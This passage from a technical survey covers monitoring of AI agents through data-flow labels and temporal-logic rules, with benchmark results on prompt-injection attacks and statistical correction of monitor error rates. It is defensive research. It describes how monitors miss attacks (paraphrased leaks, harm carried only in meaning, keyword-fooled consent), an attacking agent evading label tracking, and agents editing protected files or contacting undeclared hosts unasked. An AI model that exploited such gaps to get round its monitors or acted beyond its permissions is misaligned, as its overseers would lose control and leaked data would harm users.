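Another approach is to record where private data has gone, so that nobody has to judge whether a message reveals it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run shell commands. It executes each command in a disposable copy of the file system, infers from the system calls what the command did ("copy", "upload"), and keeps the changes only if the policy permits those actions. Every file is labeled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order of confidentiality.

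In their example, a company's server inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The rule allows the agent to upload only Public files.

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | permitted | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | permitted | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | denied | Sensitive |

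Commands 1 and 3 are identical, so a rule that looks only at the command can't tell them apart. With ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, the main updates are:

- copy: label(target) = label(source) ⊔ label of the target's folder
- read: label(agent's context) = label(agent's context) ⊔ label(file)
- write: label(file) = label(file) ⊔ label(agent's context)

If the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file, the label passes to each copy, so one rule covers a chain of copies of any length. Copying a public file over the report would make the report Public again. If the agent reads the inventory into its context, the label also applies to whatever it writes afterwards.

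System calls show which files a program opened, but not what it did with the contents. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if the output was a fixed sentence. If the tracing misses no path, the labels can be too strict but never too lenient.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope on two benchmarks of system administration and software work. It stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other (4.7% overall). Claude Code's auto mode, given the same policy as text, caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of harmless runs. Overly strict data labels caused few of Tether's 74 false alarms. In 50, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it contacted an undeclared host. The other 17 came from commands that touched private files, such as a text search that opens every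 file on the disk.

The 100% applies only within a scope that excludes background processes, databases and attacks that depend on meaning. Among the runs outside that scope that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required someone to inspect the content. Rates might also be worse on new tasks, because the researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark records. Tracked labels can also be wrong. An attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version that overlooked some ways of linking files, and in none after two rounds of repairs.

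CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, applies the same idea to an agent's plan before anything runs. Each value in the plan has one of four levels: trusted, from the user, from an untrusted tool, or extracted by a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted level among them. Suppose a plan reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and writes to that address. The rule

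AG(send message → recipient trusted),

where AG means "always, on every path", rejects the plan, because the address came from the model. The model may still extract addresses, but a wrong or manipulated answer can't decide where the message goes.

CaMeLoT also fails closed, treating a value as untrusted if it can't determine the value's origin before the run. It can express 22 of the 28 security policies of CaMeL, the system it extends. Most of the other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. On 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack, both systems blocked the same 17.

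### What the labels miss and what they block

If the operator labels calendar entries private, the assistant's context becomes private at step 3, and the monitor stops the email at step 6 however the assistant words it. A paraphrase might fool a classifier, but it can't get past this rule. However, the same label also stops "Thursday no longer works, could we meet on Monday?", which reveals nothing private. To release that message, somebody has to judge whether its text contains private information, which is the same judgment that the proposition "leak" requires.

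Palumbo and colleagues measured how much broad labels reduce task completion. On AgentDojo, an agent protected only by repeating the user's request completed 83.7% of harmless tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. With a policy that blocks important actions once untrusted text has entered the context, the agent completed 33.2% of the tasks, and attack success fell to 0.6%. With a finer policy that checks where each argument came from and whether the user asked for the action, it completed 62.5%, with attack success of 0.9%. The finer policy therefore recovered more than half of the lost tasks with almost no loss of security, but it still caused a fifth of all harmless tasks to fail.

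Labels can't detect harm that lies only in meaning. If an agent may edit a program and adds malicious code to it, the data flows look the same as for an honest edit. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded against LEANGUARD, the monitor had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's reply, for example a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis. Labels also protect only data from labelled sources. If the manager mentions the treatment in the chat and the operator has left chat messages public, the assistant can repeat it to anyone.

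### Keywords in place of a model

Palumbo and colleagues called an earlier version of their system PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems). *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%. Its airline rules depended partly on what customers had said. According to *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), PCAS checked this by searching the messages for words from hand-written lists.

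A word list always gives the same answer for the same text, and a reviewer can read it, but it still makes labelling errors. A list built around "bags" may miss a customer who mentions "two suitcases". For "consent", a list containing "go on" wrongly accepts the manager's reply at step 5, because the match doesn't depend on what the assistant had offered. Removing "go on" would make the list miss the phrase when it is real consent.

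Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the customer confirmed a summary. Their system shows a model the whole conversation and lets it block a proposed change, which is the restricting role. When they removed the dialogue from the model's prompt, the agent succeeded in none of the 104 runs that required a change, compared with 26% when the dialogue was included. An operator who wants code to decide "consent" therefore has to have customers give it through a form instead of in conversation.

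### Choosing the learned propositions for the Northgate assistant

Polarity gives a test for replacing a learned proposition with code. A substitute for "leak" may be true too often, and one for "consent" too rarely, but not the other way round, so that its errors can only block harmless messages. For the assistant, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Keep "send" structural.
2. Replace "consent" with an approval button under a preview that shows the recipient and the full text. The approval covers that message only.
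3. Replace "leak" with "the assistant has read private data", written O private_read, and label every source that may contain such data. This gives the strict rule G((send ∧ O private_read) → approved).
4. Run the strict rule on ordinary work and count how many approvals it demands. If the manager can tolerate that number, no learned proposition is needed.
5. Otherwise, let a model judge "leak", but only for recipients whom the manager has named in the task. If the model gives no usable answer, ask the manager.

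After step 5, the assistant may act if

¬send ∨ ¬O private_read ∨ approved ∨ (named ∧ ¬leak).

Suppose the agent sends 50 outside messages in a week. It sends 12 of them after reading private data, and nine of those 12 go to people the manager named. The strict rule requires the manager to approve all 12. If the model flags one of the nine as a leak, the manager has to approve four messages, the flagged one and the three to people the manager didn't name. If the model flags everything, the manager again has to approve all 12. If an attacker completely deceives the model, up to nine messages can go out without approval, all of them to people the manager named.

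The email to Northgate is one of those nine, so the protection at step 6 still depends on a model recognising the paraphrase. If the operator finds that unacceptable for health information, the last condition can also require that the assistant has read no medical entry. Code can recognise some medical entries from the clinic's address, and a model can mark others. That model can only add approval requests. If it marks an entry wrongly, the manager has to make an extra click, and if it misses one, the "leak" model decides as before. Once the entry "oncology clinic, second infusion" is marked, the manager sees the sentence about treatment in the preview and can delete it before the email is sent.

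## Measuring a monitor whose labels may be wrong

In the design for the Northgate assistant, a model still judges "leak" in some messages, so the operator has to measure how often the monitor's verdict is wrong. The labeller's accuracy doesn't show this, because a single false "consent" label can make the monitor miss every leak in a run, while false "leak" labels on internal steps don't affect the verdict, however many there are. The operator therefore needs to count label errors for each proposition and verdict errors for each run.

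### Finding the cause of a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict can come from the labels, the formula or the record. To find out which, the operator can proceed as follows:

1. Ask a reviewer to decide from the written policy, without seeing the formula, whether the run broke it.
2. If the monitor disagrees, have people label the learned propositions at every step, and rerun the monitor on their labels.
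3. If the new verdict matches the reviewer's, the model's labels caused the error.
4. If it doesn't, check whether the reviewer relied on a fact that is missing from the trace, such as a phone call. If so, the record is incomplete. Otherwise the formula doesn't express the policy.

Suppose the manager agrees that the assistant may tell an insurer about the treatment, and the assistant then tells Northgate. Even with correct labels, the example rule gives "satisfied", because under the rule one consent covers every recipient. The fault is in the formula, so a better labeller would not fix it.

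A person has to do the first step because the formula can't be used to check its own translation of the rule. Alamdari and colleagues translated the rules for two of their three simulations into LTL by hand, but their audit experiment could not have detected a mistranslation because its reference verdicts came from the same formulas.

If the labels are at fault, the operator can correct one proposition at a time. Suppose the labeller misses the leak at step 6 and also mistakes "fine, go on" for consent:

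| Labels for "leak" | Labels for "consent" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| model's | model's | satisfied |
| corrected | model's | satisfied |
| model's | corrected | undecided |
| corrected | corrected | violated |

Neither correction reveals the violation by itself, so this test alone would not trace the miss to either proposition. The operator should also start from the correct labels and put back the model's labels for one proposition at a time. Here, that shows that each error is enough to hide the violation on its own. These reruns take almost no compute because they need no further calls to the model.

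Sometimes a model detects a problem but the system doesn't use its output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders. A language-model judge wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 test conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores. It passed all 220 conversations, and would have done so even with better labels. An operator can find this kind of failure by running a trace with a known violation through the whole system.

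### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues measured verdicts by replaying recorded runs. Each of their five general rules requires an approval before one class of risky action. Besides AgentDojo and STAC, they used R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% | 68.0–72.1% |
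| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% | 67.7–75.7% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% | 22.0–37.8% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% | 19.1–28.7% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% | 12.4–21.2% |

The temporal logic is an unlikely source of error, since four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, all flagged 347 STAC attacks. The test of corrected tool labels shows roughly how much the labels contributed. The corrections recovered about 190 of the 577 missed attacks on AgentDojo, or a third, but only about six of 136 on STAC. Most of the STAC misses end in an action that none of the five rules covers, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter, so catching them would require new rules.

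On R-Judge, most of the harm is in what the agent writes, such as a privacy leak or unsafe advice. Rules about types of action can't detect this harm, so a monitor for such cases needs propositions judged by a learned classifier. The action rules flagged unsafe records only about one and a half times as often as safe ones.

The false alarms on AgentDojo have a different cause. Its runs contain no approvals, so the five rules flag every action they classify as risky, just as a keyword filter would. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also moves money, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

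The payee rule, which flags only transfers to unknown accounts, reduces this problem but also detects fewer attacks. In banking, a flag was 1.8 times as common in successful attacks as in harmless runs under the general rule, and 2.9 times as common under the payee rule. However, GPT-4o, the model studied in detail, had only 25 harmless banking runs, so the intervals for the two false-alarm rates are wide and overlap (27–63% and 12–43%).

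Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled harmless runs from all the recorded models. Of 700 banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged, and it flagged no new ones. The reported p-value of about 10⁻²² is less impressive than it looks, because the payee rule only adds a condition to the alarm and so could never have flagged a new run. The 700 runs also repeat about 25 tasks under 28 configurations, so they aren't 700 independent tests. The reduction of about 11 percentage points is more informative. In the full set of five rules, using the payee rule and a similar one for email recipients lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.0% to 24.2%, with detection almost unchanged. The gain was smaller because other rules still flagged many of the same runs.

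### What the recordings lack

The 123 harmless runs are too few to confirm a low false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate as high as 2.4%. The recordings also have no timestamps, so they can't test time limits on consent. Approvals are so rare (R-Judge has only two) that a monitor could be very bad at recognising consent and still score well on all three collections.

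τ-bench, where 52.5% of runs contain consent before the agent changes a record, shows that this gap is avoidable. Its users send an average of seven messages per run, compared with 2.6 in STAC. But 88.7% of τ-bench runs include a change, which leaves about 720 runs in which the agent changed something and the text search found no earlier consent. The agent may have broken the policy, or the user may have agreed in words that the search didn't recognise. τ-bench also contains no attacks, so it can't measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues would like a benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attack labels.

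They also propose that every recorded event should have twelve fields:

| Fields | What they let a rule check |
|---|---|
| timestamp | time limits |
| actor, tool, action | who did what |
| object, recipient | what the action affected and who received it |
| source, trust domain | where a value came from and whether to trust it |
| approval ID, session ID | which approval applies and whether a contact predates the session |
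| state before, state after | what the action changed |

The fields help only if the agent gives users a chance to approve its actions. They also don't record what a user knew when approving, so "fine, go on" could receive an approval ID like any other reply. An operator who uses learned propositions should also store each label and its score, the version of the labelling model, and the exact text that the model received. Without these records, nobody can later reproduce a wrong label or find out why the model assigned it.

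### Flagged attacks and prevented attacks

A monitor can prevent harm only if it raises the alarm in time. On the successful AgentDojo attacks, the five rules first fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of runs, and at that call in another 17.7%. When they fired before it, they did so a median of one call ahead. On STAC, they fired before the final step in only 11.8% of attacks and at that step in 61.5%.

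These figures don't show how many attacks a live monitor would stop. Some early flags must come from the user's own task, since the same rules flag harmless runs, and blocking a legitimate payment might not stop the attack. Recordings of unblocked runs also can't show how the agent would react to a block. The number of legitimate tasks that would fail is equally uncertain, because a wrongly blocked agent might ask for approval and finish its task, or it might give up. To measure prevention, a team has to run the same tasks with and without the monitor and count the successful attacks and completed tasks, as the tests of Kairos and LEANGUARD did.

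### From the flagged rate to the violation rate

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of an operator's runs. The true violation rate may be higher or lower, because some flags are false alarms and some violations raise no flag. Let π be the true rate, Se (sensitivity) the share of violating runs that the monitor flags, and Sp (specificity) the share of compliant runs that it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate is then

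p = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp),

and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the estimated violation rate is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 23 break the rule. The monitor flags 21 of them, along with 29 of the 977 compliant runs.

The uncorrected rate is right only when false alarms and misses cancel out, which for this monitor happens at a true rate of 23%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on skills for agents, measured a rate close to the point where its own classifier's errors cancel out. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected rate was 26.5%. When violations are rare, most errors are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted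 Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is 3% and the measured rate is 5%, so the correction is essential.

#### How uncertain the estimate is

The operator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have judged, and small errors in them matter. If the specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the same 5% flagged rate would be consistent with no violations at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the estimate:

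[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of monitored runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of compliant and violating runs that people have judged. For 10,000 monitored runs, their formula, with its adjustments for small samples, gives these intervals:

| Runs judged by people | 95% interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|
| None (sensitivity and specificity known exactly) | 1.8–2.8% |
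| 400 compliant, 50 violating | 0.0–4.1% |
| 400 compliant, 500 violating | 0.0–4.0% |
| 4,000 compliant, 50 violating | 1.5–3.2% |

Adding 450 violating runs hardly narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating runs gives about ten compliant runs for every violating one.

The formula also treats runs as independent, although many may come from the same user. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses a similar problem when comparing reviews of scientific papers. It repeatedly resamples whole papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the corrected results. An operator could resample users in the same way.

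#### When the correction fails

The divisor Se + Sp − 1 is 0.87 in the example. If it were 0.1, dividing by it would multiply any error in the numerator by ten. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the divisor for a model that judged answers to biology questions and found 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In those tests, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the results of both could rank the worse model first with apparent confidence. An operator who compares two versions of an assistant should therefore measure the monitor's error rates on each.

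Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when violations become more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For a temporal monitor, both can fall as labelling errors add up over longer runs, so the operator should correct short and long runs separately. Both must also be measured on whole runs, because a labeller's sensitivity on single messages can't be used to correct the measured share of runs with violations.

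Another method starts from the flagged rate and adds the average difference between human and monitor verdicts on a random sample of runs. If the monitor flags 5% of all runs, and in the sample it flags 5.2% while people find violations in 2.4%, the estimate is 5 + (2.4 − 5.2) = 2.2%. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a refined version of this method more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. It also performed better in Fiedler's own simulations when the judge was poor. But the sample has to come from the runs the operator wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that the method is biased if violations are more common in the sample than in those runs.

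Rogan and Gladen's correction can't recover the true defect rate when the fraction of conversations flagged, p, is 0, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

### Reviewing runs that raised no alarm

To estimate sensitivity, the operator has to look for missed violations among the unflagged runs. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in AI compilers, did this kind of check on the filter that selected its bug reports. People confirmed that 264 of the 780 reports that passed the filter were relevant. They also checked a random sample of 600 excluded reports and found four more relevant ones, which implies about 45 missed reports in all and a sensitivity of 264/(264 + 45) = 85%. Because the estimate depends on only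 four missed reports, the total missed could be from 14 to 111, and the sensitivity from 70% to 95%.

Missed violations may be rare in an agent's runs. If 230 of the operator's 10,000 runs break the rule and the monitor misses 23 of them, those 23 are among the 9,500 unflagged runs. A random sample of 600 unflagged runs would contain 1.5 missed violations on average, and about 22% of such samples would contain none.

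Dobi and colleagues find more violations by making riskier items more likely to be selected. Every item can still be selected, and they weight each result by one over its probability of selection, so the oversampling doesn't distort the estimate. Suppose the labeller was unsure about an important label in 500 of the unflagged runs, and these runs contain 15 of the 23 misses. If people review 300 of these runs and 300 of the other 9,000, they will find about nine misses on average. Each miss found in the first group counts as 500/300 ≈ 1.7 misses, and each one found in the second counts as 9,000/300 = 30. The estimated total is still uncertain, because a single miss found in the second group raises it by 30. But the operator now has about nine cases to study to learn why the monitor fails. People still need to review the second group, because it contains the violations that the labeller missed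 with confidence.

If the reviewers find no violations, the operator can still put an upper limit on the violation rate. When a share r of the runs break the rule and a reviewer recognises a share s of violations, the chance of finding none in n runs is (1 − rs)ⁿ. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated that ruling out a rate of 5% would take about 75 clean records for human reviewers who recognise 80% of flaws and about 120 for an AI scanner that recognises half. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the same human reviewers would need about 3,700.

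The assumption that people miss some violations is realistic. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common, and in seven of the eight disagreements one of them had missed a genuine defect. Such reviewers would find too few of the monitor's misses, so an audit that relied on them would overestimate its sensitivity. The operator can estimate the shortfall by having two people review part of the sample. If the two reviewers in the study had made independent errors and no false reports, the overlap would imply about 15 × 9/8 ≈ 17 defective conversations, one more than they found between them. If both tend to overlook the same subtle cases, the true number is higher.
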